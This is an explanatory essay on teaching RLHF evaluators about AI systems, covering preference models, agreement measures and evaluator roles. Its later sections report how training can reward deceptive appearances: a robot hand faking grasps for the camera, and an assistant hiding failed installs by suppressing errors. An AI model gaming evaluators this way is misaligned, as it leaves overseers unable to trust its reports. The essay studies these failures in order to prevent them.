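# Teaching evaluators how an AI works before asking for their feedback

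## What evaluators do and what they might be taught

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. A person compares two examples of that behaviour and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. An algorithm then adjusts the system to do more of what people picked. Chatbot developers rely on RLHF because most people can recognise a tactful or helpful answer, but nobody can write a formula for one. Researchers call the people who make these choices annotators, labellers, raters or teachers. The word "evaluator" covers all of them, as well as people whose judgments are used to test a system rather than train it.

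Evaluators have beliefs about what the AI can do, what the task requires, and what happens to their answers afterwards. Some of these beliefs are false, so it seems natural to teach evaluators something about the AI before asking for their feedback. A stronger view is that feedback from people who don't understand the system is worthless. Whether either view is right depends partly on how an evaluator's choice changes the AI.

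### From a choice to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks. Their evaluators, mostly paid contractors, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari video game. For each pair they marked the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". With a language model, evaluators compare texts instead of clips. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests politely acknowledging the delay and offering a reason, and the other suggests just saying you were busy. The evaluator's choice of the polite answer is recorded as one data point.

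From many such choices developers build a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward, standing for how good the answer is. No evaluator ever supplies that number. The developers have only the choices to go on, so they need an assumption about how a hidden score would produce a visible choice. The usual one is the logistic formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

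$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted chance that an evaluator prefers one option over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and as the gap widens, the chance of preferring the option with the higher reward approaches 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

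To fit the reward model, developers minimise a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

where μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the evaluator picked A, the other way round for B, and both are one half for a tie. The loss is small when the formula gave a high probability to what the evaluator actually chose. Summed over the whole dataset, a low loss means rewards that make the recorded choices as unsurprising as possible.

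Suppose the reward model currently gives the polite answer 2 and the curt answer 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the polite answer a 73% chance of being chosen. If the evaluator picks it, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the evaluator picks the curt one, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training shifts the scores to reduce the loss, in proportion to one minus the probability of the choice made, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The unexpected choice therefore moves the scores nearly three times as much as the expected one, whether the evaluator had a good reason for it or misread the question.

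Developers then train the AI itself. The AI produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the AI's policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the model's earlier behaviour. Zeng and colleagues also describe a popular variant, direct preference optimization, which applies the same choice formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. Some developers now let a second AI do part of the rating, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) observes that in one such scheme people still choose the principles that the rating AI applies.

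A false belief shared by many evaluators can do far more damage than random errors. If 73 of 100 evaluators comparing two answers pick the polite one, the best-fitting gap in reward is log(73/27), or about 1. If a tenth of the evaluators start answering at random, the expected count drops to about 71 and the gap shrinks to 0.88, which still favors the polite answer. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm allows for this kind of error by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. But if many evaluators wrongly believe that the professor had asked for a one-line reply with no excuses, and only 40 pick the polite answer, the best-fitting gap becomes log(40/60), or about −0.41, and the AI learns to be curt. Adding ten thousand evaluators with the same belief would only reinforce this result. A mistaken belief and an unusual taste produce the same click, so the data can't be used to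 tell them apart.

### What there is to teach

"Understanding the AI" covers knowledge of the task and its environment, of how the AI reaches its outputs, of how the feedback will be used, and of the standard to judge by. For an evaluator comparing two chatbot answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together, it would help to know some pharmacology, and whether the chatbot looked the interaction up or composed its answer, including the citation, from memory. The evaluator might also want to know that the algorithm credits an answer as a whole, so choosing an answer for its clear opening paragraph also rewards the bad advice further down. Somebody also has to decide whether a cautious answer is better than a fuller one.

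The contractors' instructions that Christiano and colleagues reprint show how unevenly developers can cover these topics. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes, because short clips often leave a newcomer unsure what the game is about. They learned that they were helping to teach an AI, but almost nothing about how it worked. They also got a rule for giving feedback: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A short guide gave the standard for judging each game. It lists the driving game Enduro twice, once with the aim of passing as many cars as possible and once with the aim of staying level with them, so an evaluator could not have worked out which aim was wanted just from being good at the game.

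The rule about judging only what happens in the clip matters because the logistic formula, which turns rewards into choices, doesn't specify which total the evaluator is supposed to compare when behaviour unfolds over many steps. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that every algorithm using the formula makes an assumption about this, whether or not its designers state it. The evaluator might be adding up the good and bad events in the clip (its partial return) or judging how far the decisions fell short of the best available (its regret). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference mostly disappears for a single chatbot reply. It matters again when an AI agent works through a long task.

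Teaching evaluators the standard, unlike teaching them the other subjects, raises the question of whose standard it is. Coyne distinguishes evaluators who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, evaluators who supply evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, and evaluators who have authority to decide because they represent the public. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT fits the first description. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered evaluators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let evaluators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Drilling evaluators in the designers' judgment is good practice if their job is to extend it, but if they are there to speak for the public, it removes the independence that gave their answers any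 authority. Coyne adds that many instructions don't specify which role evaluators have. An evaluator told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community opinion or personal conviction.

Developers can teach any of this in three ways. Briefing gives evaluators information once, before they start judging. Training adds practice and correction. Tool assistance shows explanations, suggestions or critiques on the screen while they judge. These categories overlap a little. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider changing only the wording of the question, which works like a very short briefing repeated at every comparison. The effect of teaching evaluators once may not last. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in evaluators' labels over time as a common fault of preference data, and recommends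 calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it.

Selecting evaluators is different from teaching them, though in practice the two are combined. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, reports that Meta tested prospective labellers on their understanding of its guidelines, though it is unclear whether those who compared answers took the tests. A company that screens its evaluators and then trains them will struggle to tell which step improved the data.

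### The argument for teaching

Spelled out, the case for teaching evaluators needs five premises.

1. Beliefs about the AI and its task shape the feedback people give.
2. Without teaching, those beliefs are often wrong in ways that matter.
3. Teaching can correct them at a bearable cost.
4. Corrected beliefs lead to better feedback.
5. Teaching doesn't add errors as large as the ones it removes.

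*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first step of this argument with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a long detour inland. An evaluator sees a clip of each route, and the car arrives safely in both. An evaluator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who suspects that it wobbles will prefer the detour. Both want a quick, safe trip and disagree only about how well the car drives. If the trained car then copies the cliff drive imperfectly and goes over the edge, the first evaluator's preference will have contributed to the crash. In a simplified version, where the risky option ends in a win or an equally large loss, the safe option is better once the car takes the losing action more than half the time.

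So far this favours teaching, but the correct belief is hard to define because it depends on how the AI will behave after training, which nobody knows yet. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads evaluators to give the preferences that produce the best policy training can achieve, and they concede that holding it may require an oracle's knowledge. If the AI could represent any policy, and feedback were unlimited and error-free, the ideal would be to assume perfect behaviour. A briefing that dwells on today's failures could therefore make evaluators too cautious for the system they are helping to build.

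Evaluators may also have no belief to correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In those cases, teaching supplies a judgment more than it corrects one. This concern is strongest for questions of value and much weaker for questions such as whether a piece of code runs.

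The relative cost of a lesson depends heavily on how long the evaluator works. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take roughly five hours, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage. A lesson of five minutes of play adds less than 2% to that, but it adds a sixth for someone who makes only 500 comparisons in about half an hour. Evaluators also may not learn from the lesson. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a person who has received an explanation has not necessarily understood more, and Dandekar and colleagues expect the value of telling evaluators about an AI's limitations to depend on whether the evaluators can understand those limitations.

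Whether correcting evaluators' beliefs improves their feedback depends on how "better" is defined. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limited result about the expected return of the policy trained on that feedback. Let δ be the error in an evaluator's estimate of an action's value, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each step of delay puts on future rewards. The error lowers the policy's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, an error of one point can lower it by up to ten. The proof assumes single-step clips, evaluators who always choose according to their estimates, and policies simple enough to write out as a table, which are conditions far from those of a language model. The result is also only an upper bound. An error too small to change any choice doesn't lower the return, so correcting it wouldn't help.

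Teaching evaluators about an AI can inform their feedback or steer it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators how the current AI behaves, and they distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the samples are representative. A developer who shows videos of the AI but leaves out the crashes gets different votes than one who includes them. Honest teaching can also mislead evaluators if they anchor on the first example they see.

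Together, the five premises support only the weak claim that teaching improves feedback enough to be worth doing. The strong claim, that feedback without teaching is useless, needs much more support. Choices are useless when they carry no information about what people value, as when evaluators toss a coin, but an evaluator with a few wrong ideas about cars still prefers the one that stays on the road. The strong claim is most plausible for teaching the standard evaluators should judge by, since nobody would guess without being told that the Enduro player is meant to stay level with the other cars. It looks much weaker for teaching how the AI works, since Christiano and colleagues set out to let non-experts train the AI, and most of their evaluators had never encountered the algorithm.

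The weak claim holds only if teaching evaluators is a better use of the money than the alternatives. Developers could spend it on collecting more comparisons, which would reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of false beliefs that evaluators share. They could also adapt the algorithm to the way people give feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this as the longer-term aim, but noted that an algorithm must already be able to interpret some feedback before it can learn how to interpret feedback.

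## What counts as better feedback

To test whether teaching improves feedback, researchers must first decide how to measure the improvement. They mostly use four measures: how often evaluators agree with one another, how often they match a known correct answer, how closely their choices follow the formula the algorithm assumes, and how well the AI performs after training on those choices. A lesson can raise one measure and lower another, so reporting only one can mislead readers.

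### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is the cheapest to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer. The simplest version is the share of items that two evaluators label the same way, but this flatters them, since two people answering yes/no questions by tossing coins would agree half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, calculates it from P_o, the observed share of agreement, and P_e, the share expected if each evaluator handed out labels at random, at their own usual rates:

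$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when two people disagree more than chance would predict.

Accuracy is the share of items an evaluator gets right, and it can fall while kappa rises. Suppose two evaluators check 100 chatbot answers for factual errors, and half of the answers contain one. Each evaluator is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over good and bad answers. On average they are both right on 64 items and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68. Each says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement (P_e) is 0.5 and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.36. A trainer then teaches them to treat any answer with a citation as correct. Both follow this rule exactly, and it is wrong on 25 items. They now agree on every item, so kappa rises to 1, but their accuracy falls from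 80% to 75%.

The lesson also makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Before it, at least one evaluator was wrong on 36 items, and the two disagreed on 32 of those, so a supervisor would have known to check them. Afterwards, both gave the same wrong answer on 25 items, with no disagreement to flag them. James notes more generally that agreement shows only that people apply a scheme consistently, and that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce a lot of it.

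Low kappa is also easy to misread, especially when evaluators are looking for something rare. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark about news articles that trigger cognitive biases, two annotators searched 50 articles for appeals to what everyone else believes. One found them in three articles and the other in four. They gave the same verdict on 45 of the 50 articles (90%), but the agreement expected by chance (P_e) was 0.87, so kappa was only 0.23. The totals imply that both found an appeal in only one article, and that the other 44 agreements were on articles where neither found one. Evaluators screening thousands of mostly harmless chatbot answers for a few dangerous ones would likewise agree mostly on the harmless answers.

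For training an AI, the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human error, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. When the errors were random, the network tolerated very low kappa (a measure of agreement between annotators), and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing the network against the annotators' labels then overstated its performance, because those labels had the same fault. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, which many researchers in the field had treated as a guarantee of quality. Developers who test a reward model on held-out choices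 from the evaluators who trained it risk overstating its performance in the same way.

A check against correct answers would catch the citation rule, but somebody has to supply the answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that preference data usually has no true label, since two careful people can prefer different replies. An expert who rechecks an annotator's choices therefore can't easily tell carelessness from a difference in taste. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to recheck 100 to 500 choices per annotator to tell a careful one from a careless one, even under very optimistic assumptions about what the expert knows. If an annotator makes about 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that can afford that much rechecking could have the experts do the labelling instead.

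### Fit and downstream performance

Fit measures how closely evaluators' choices follow the algorithm's preference model, which is its assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate it with the same cross-entropy loss that trains reward models, but they use the true rewards instead of learning rewards from the choices. A lower loss means a better fit. They could use the true rewards because they had set them in a simple delivery game and taught them to the participants, but nobody has the true rewards for a chatbot's answers.

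In the game, a van loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one clip shows the van making three moves straight toward the destination, for a total of −3, and another shows it making three moves the opposite way and picking up a coin, for a total of −2. The coin clip is one point better by partial return, so the logistic formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. That chance drops below 1% if the formula uses regret, because the van gains one point from the coin but ends up six moves farther from the destination than in the other clip, which makes the coin clip five points worse.

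A sensible answer to "Which van drove better?" can be a bad input for an algorithm based on partial return. If an evaluator picks the van that is heading for its destination, the algorithm would infer that coins have negative value, because the two clips' totals differ only by the coin.

Researchers can improve fit by changing the algorithm or by training the people who give feedback. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) changed the algorithm, and found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return and led to AI behaviour closer to what people wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the people, and found that better fit does not always make feedback more useful. Participants trained to judge by partial return made choices that fit that model better, but an AI that learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

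Downstream performance, meaning how well the trained AI performs, is the measure closest to what developers care about. It is easy to score in the delivery game, where a van that moves at random gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1. For language models, it is slow and expensive to measure and reveals little about any one evaluator. Liu and colleagues note that developers pool each annotator's choices with other people's and often with AI-generated data, then judge the finished model on dozens of metrics.

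Better feedback may also fail to produce a better AI for reasons unrelated to the evaluators. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified kind of language model, that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train the AI far more slowly than one that ranks nearly all of them wrongly. Training speed depends on how far apart the scores are for answers the AI is likely to give, as well as on their order. For example, a reward model might give gibberish a score of −1 and every sensible answer a score between 0.50 and 0.51. Its ranking could be perfect, but an AI that already writes sensible answers would learn very slowly from it.

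Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory and also showed that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another. A lesson could therefore turn many wrong votes into right ones without improving the next model after the same amount of training, so a lack of improvement in that model is weak evidence that the teaching failed.

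### Effort, detail and what the AI gains

Giving feedback also takes effort, and evaluators put in less of it over time. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured this at the University of Florida in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*. They recruited 149 people, with a median age of 20, to check written descriptions of short video clips for extra course credit. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest had at least one error. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips and used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing free text. The researchers excluded 13 people whose average quality score was below 60%, which left 136.

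Yes/no answers were the fastest, and the two methods that involved typing were the slowest. Free text had the highest average quality, but its quality fell sharply in the last quarter of the session, to below the scores for selecting and replacing words. The scoring partly favoured free text. The researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and gave credit for each part handled correctly. People who typed could earn extra credit for adding correct details, while a yes/no answer could only score 0 or 1.

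In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two video-and-text AI models on 80 of the clips, then tested whether they could tell if a description matched its video.

| Feedback given to the model | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The ranking by accuracy is nearly the reverse of the ranking by speed, but the evidence for the accuracy ranking is thin. The test set had only ten clips, so free text's ten-point lead over yes/no answers on the first model amounts to a single clip. The researchers also put the human feedback into the model's prompt, so a model that had learned nothing about video could do well by repeating a "no" from the prompt. The experiment therefore tells us more about how well a model reads feedback than about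 how much it learns from it, which is what matters for RLHF.

Better evidence on detailed feedback comes from a test in which the researchers had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the simpler kinds of feedback as full sentences. With replaced words, where a person had supplied the detail, Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. With yes/no answers, it fell from 65% to 26%, below the result with no feedback at all, because Llama 3 had to guess what was wrong with the description and often guessed badly.

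The study shows that a developer can change the quality of feedback by redesigning the form, which is one of the easier alternatives to a lesson. It can't show what teaching adds, because all the participants received instructions and two practice examples.

### When there is no correct answer

Some comparisons have no correct answer, such as when one evaluator likes a warm reply and another likes a brisk one. High agreement isn't obviously good in these cases. A more relevant fifth test is whether the feedback still expresses the evaluator's own values after the teaching.

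Liu and colleagues suggest something that can serve as a first step, which is to show an evaluator some of the same comparisons twice. Let η be the share of items the evaluator considers carefully, and δ the chance that even a careful answer amounts to a guess the second time. The probability of giving the same answer twice is then

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

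With δ at 0.1, someone who considers 90% of the items carefully repeats about 90% of their answers, and someone who considers 60% carefully repeats 77%. Having unusual taste doesn't lower the share of answers a person repeats. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose considering this stability alongside agreement between people to help explain why labels differ. Evaluators who disagree with one another but rarely contradict themselves probably hold different views, while those who also contradict themselves may be careless or unsure what the question means.

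Consistent answers don't necessarily reflect the evaluator's own values. An evaluator drilled to pick the shorter reply would give almost all the same answers again, whatever they privately thought of them. To tell whose values the answers express, someone would have to find out why they changed after the lesson. Suppose an evaluator prefers the fuller of two answers about a medicine, then switches after learning that its citation is invented. They wanted trustworthy information both before and after the lesson. But if they switch because the trainer says the company likes short answers, their choice reflects the company's preference. Asking evaluators which answer they would want for themselves would distinguish the two cases.

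Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people turn values into choices, not the values themselves. But their participants judged by points the researchers had assigned, so the experiments can't show what happens to people's own values.

### Correcting an evaluator or overriding one

Replacing an evaluator's judgment can be acceptable when the evaluator's job is to apply someone else's. In the role that Coyne calls *extension*, evaluators answer as they think the designers would, so the designers have no reason to avoid overruling them. Any lesson that brings these evaluators closer to the designers' view counts as a correction, and the natural test is how often their labels match the designers' own. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, for example, counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

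The obvious objection to extension is that it lets a few designers decide how a system used by the public should behave, which Coyne describes as a risk of elitism and paternalism. The objection is weak when they are deciding how cheerful a company's chatbot should sound, but much stronger when they are deciding what it should say about a disputed election. Extension does at least keep the company responsible, since it can't blame its annotators for applying the preferences it gave them.

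When an evaluator's judgment serves as *evidence*, it gives the designers a reason to believe something they otherwise might not. On a factual question, such as whether a dose is safe, a pharmacology lesson corrects evaluators by improving their ability to judge. A lesson that tells them which answers to mark as safe overrides their judgment, and a hundred evaluators who repeat its verdict supply no more evidence than the person who wrote it. High agreement is a good sign here only if the evaluators reached their judgments independently.

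The designers may instead want to know what a community believes, for instance whether people find a joke offensive. Teaching evaluators about the community's views can help if their job is to predict those views. But if an evaluator is part of a representative sample, changing their opinion spoils the sample, much as a pollster would by arguing with respondents. Coyne advises against using agreement or the designers' labels to check these evaluators, because their disagreement is part of what the designers want to learn.

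Feedback can serve as evidence only when there is something for it to be evidence of. Coyne accepts that reasonable people keep disagreeing on some questions that no independent standard settles, and he considers it unsuitable to treat feedback as evidence there. Even on factual questions, choosing evaluators for their expertise can backfire. James warns that a uniform group of experts may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases.

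*Authority* means that evaluators' choices give the designers a reason to act, whether or not the choices are correct. It comes from who the evaluators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, and thinks they must be randomly drawn from the public or representative of it, and have the designers' consent. Designers can teach evaluators what an AI can do, or what a policy would lead to, without overriding them, just as legislators can be briefed on a bill and still cast their own votes. But teaching evaluators how to weigh caution against helpfulness does override them. Coyne adds that designers also undermine evaluators' authority by calibrating them with worked examples, selecting them for agreement with the designers or overruling them when they deviate.

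Coyne argues that evaluators can have authority over the people who hire them, write their questions and decide how to count their votes, because organisations sometimes create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. This is sound in principle, but few existing annotation projects work this way. Crowdworkers are rarely a representative sample, and a developer who can discard inconvenient votes hasn't given up any power. By claiming that the public decided, the developer could then avoid responsibility for choices it still controlled.

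A single chatbot reply can involve all of these roles, so Coyne recommends splitting the evaluation into separate questions. For a reply about vaccines, a developer could train evaluators in medicine before asking whether the facts are right, and give them a style guide before asking about tone. Before asking a representative group whether the chatbot should take a side on mandatory vaccination, the developer could explain what each option would mean for users, then leave the group to weigh the options.

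## Knowing the task and what the AI did in it

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people to compare video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

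The evaluators presumably knew what a grasp was and wanted to see one, but they misjudged what had happened in the clip, and that was enough to train the wrong behaviour. The case supports the first two premises of the argument for teaching, that beliefs shape feedback and that untaught evaluators' beliefs can be wrong in ways that matter. But it is a single anecdote with no figures for how many votes were mistaken, and the remedy was to improve the picture rather than teach the evaluators.

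Evaluators need to know how a task works and also what the AI did in it, and teaching can't always help if they can't see what the AI did. Christiano and colleagues' contractors had practised each Atari game, yet the AI trained on their feedback never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. With simulated feedback based on the game's real score, the AI eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge. In their robot tasks, they also dropped the usual penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints), because evaluators can't see torque in a video, even if they have been taught mechanics.

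### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Researchers call it partial observability when an evaluator sees only part of what the AI did or caused. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's summary of a web search usually hasn't seen the pages the chatbot read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches an AI in this situation.

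In their model, an evaluator sees an observation o, such as a video or a log, and considers what might have happened. The evaluator gives each possible sequence of events s a probability B(s | o), and judges the behaviour by its average value under those beliefs:

$$G_{\text{believed}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here G(s) is the true value of the events to the evaluator. The evaluator chooses between two observations according to the usual logistic formula, but with believed values in place of true ones. A standard algorithm doesn't account for this substitution, so it trains the AI to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

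Appearance and reality can differ in two directions. The evaluator overestimates some behaviour and underestimates other behaviour, so for any policy the averages satisfy

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

If RLHF settles on a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, evaluators must overestimate that policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, because the AI has given up real value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

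They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever none of the policies that look best is actually best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation, but it doesn't assume that the AI intends to deceive anyone. The robot hand, for example, is a case of deceptive inflation that arose because training rewarded whatever evaluators mistook for a grasp.

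### Why more suspicion can backfire

Warning evaluators who are too trusting can go wrong, as an example from Lang and colleagues shows. An AI assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. A working CUDA installation adds 10 points. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers installed and nothing after that, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

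Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, which makes it worth trying, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The evaluator marks the silent log down by 3 points but would mark a visible failure down by 5, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. The evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure to prevent this. A briefing on how to suppress error messages might raise the evaluator's suspicion to 90%. The evaluator would then mark the silent log down by 5.4 points, and the assistant would score higher by leaving its errors visible.

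Now suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The assistant should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point, because attempting the installation would lower its average total to −2.5. But the suspicious evaluator sees no CUDA output in the log and gives the assistant −4.4 for stopping. So the briefing that stopped deceptive inflation now causes overjustification, in which the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

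A trainer also can't easily know how much suspicion to teach, because the right amount depends on what the AI currently does. Once the AI stops hiding errors, an honest trainer would have to tell evaluators that silence doesn't suggest a hidden error, and hiding errors would then be rewarded again. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they describe this as unrealistic.

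In another of their examples, no level of trust works. The assistant can install NumPy, a Python package, either quietly, so that the log records only errors, or with a long printout that the evaluator dislikes. Quiet installation is best. But if the evaluator trusts that an empty log means success, the assistant can skip the installation and still get the credit, without risking a visible error. If the evaluator distrusts an empty log, the assistant produces the long printout. The evaluator needs a one-line message confirming that the package was installed.

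These examples are deliberately tiny and their evaluators are simulated, but there is also evidence from real people. Lang and Forré, in the 2025 paper discussed below, cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained with RLHF misled people who had limited time or skill into thinking the models were better at answering questions and writing programs than they were.

### What a briefing corrects

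Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a story is scary or whether code contains a security flaw. Each feature has a true strength λ in the AI's behaviour, a strength ε that the evaluator believes it has, and a value R to the evaluator. The true value of the behaviour and the value the evaluator reports are

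$$G = \sum_{\text{features}} \lambda R \qquad\qquad G_{\text{reported}} = \sum_{\text{features}} \epsilon R$$

An evaluator with good values can therefore give bad feedback because ε differs from λ. This can happen when the evaluator can't see something, or when they can see everything but lack the skill to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof, which an evaluator may read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct.

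The robot hand can be described with a single feature, whether the hand has grasped the object. The following numbers are invented. A real grasp is worth 1 and a fake one 0. The evaluator believes in the fake grasp with strength 0.9, because the hand covers the object neatly, and in the real one with strength only 0.6, because the fingers are at an awkward angle. The logistic formula then gives

$$P(\text{fake} \succ \text{real}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.9-0.6)}} \approx 0.57$$

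Now a trainer explains that a hand in front of an object can appear to be holding it, and shows the evaluator what to look for, such as whether the object moves with the hand. The evaluator's belief in the fake grasp drops to 0.2, and the probability of choosing it falls to 0.40, so most votes go to the real grasp.

| | Belief in fake grasp | Belief in real grasp | Chance of preferring the fake |
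|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Briefed on the camera angle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Clear view of both clips | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The briefing corrects the order of the two clips but not the size of the gap between them. Votes from briefed evaluators imply that a real grasp is better by 0.4, when the true difference is 1. The evaluator still doubts the real grasp, since knowing that the camera can mislead doesn't reveal what the fingers are doing. A second camera, or OpenAI's white lines, could show that. (Even with a clear view, the formula expects evaluators to pick the fake 27% of the time, because it assumes that people choose somewhat at random.)

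The briefing worked in this example because it showed the evaluator how to tell the clips apart. A vaguer warning that the camera can be misleading might make the evaluator doubt every grasp. If it lowered both beliefs by 0.5, to 0.4 and 0.1, the chance of preferring the fake would still be 0.57. If the two clips looked identical, the evaluator would have to believe in both equally and choose each half the time, however good the briefing was.

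### Modelling evaluators' beliefs instead of correcting them

Lang and Forré propose leaving evaluators' beliefs as they are and correcting for them in the algorithm. In the example of the hand, untaught evaluators' votes imply that the fake clip is better by 0.3. An algorithm given their beliefs could also calculate that they thought they saw 0.3 more grasping in the fake clip. Even though most of the votes were for the wrong clip, it could then work out the right value for a full grasp, 0.3/0.3 = 1, and score each clip by what really happened.

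This works only if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to reveal the value of every feature that matters. Formally, the true feature strengths of any behaviour must be a weighted sum of the strengths evaluators believed they saw. Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who scores four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, although one piece has one. The scores fit equally well whether the evaluator hates security flaws or loves them, so the algorithm might learn to reward them. A fifth piece of code in which the evaluator does spot a flaw solves the problem, because the algorithm can learn from it how much the evaluator dislikes flaws and apply this to the one the evaluator missed.

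Teaching and modelling could therefore complement each other. If evaluators never recognise a security flaw, their feedback contains no evidence of what they think of one, so modelling their beliefs can't recover it. A lesson that helped them catch a few obvious flaws could supply that evidence, and the algorithm could then apply it to subtle ones.

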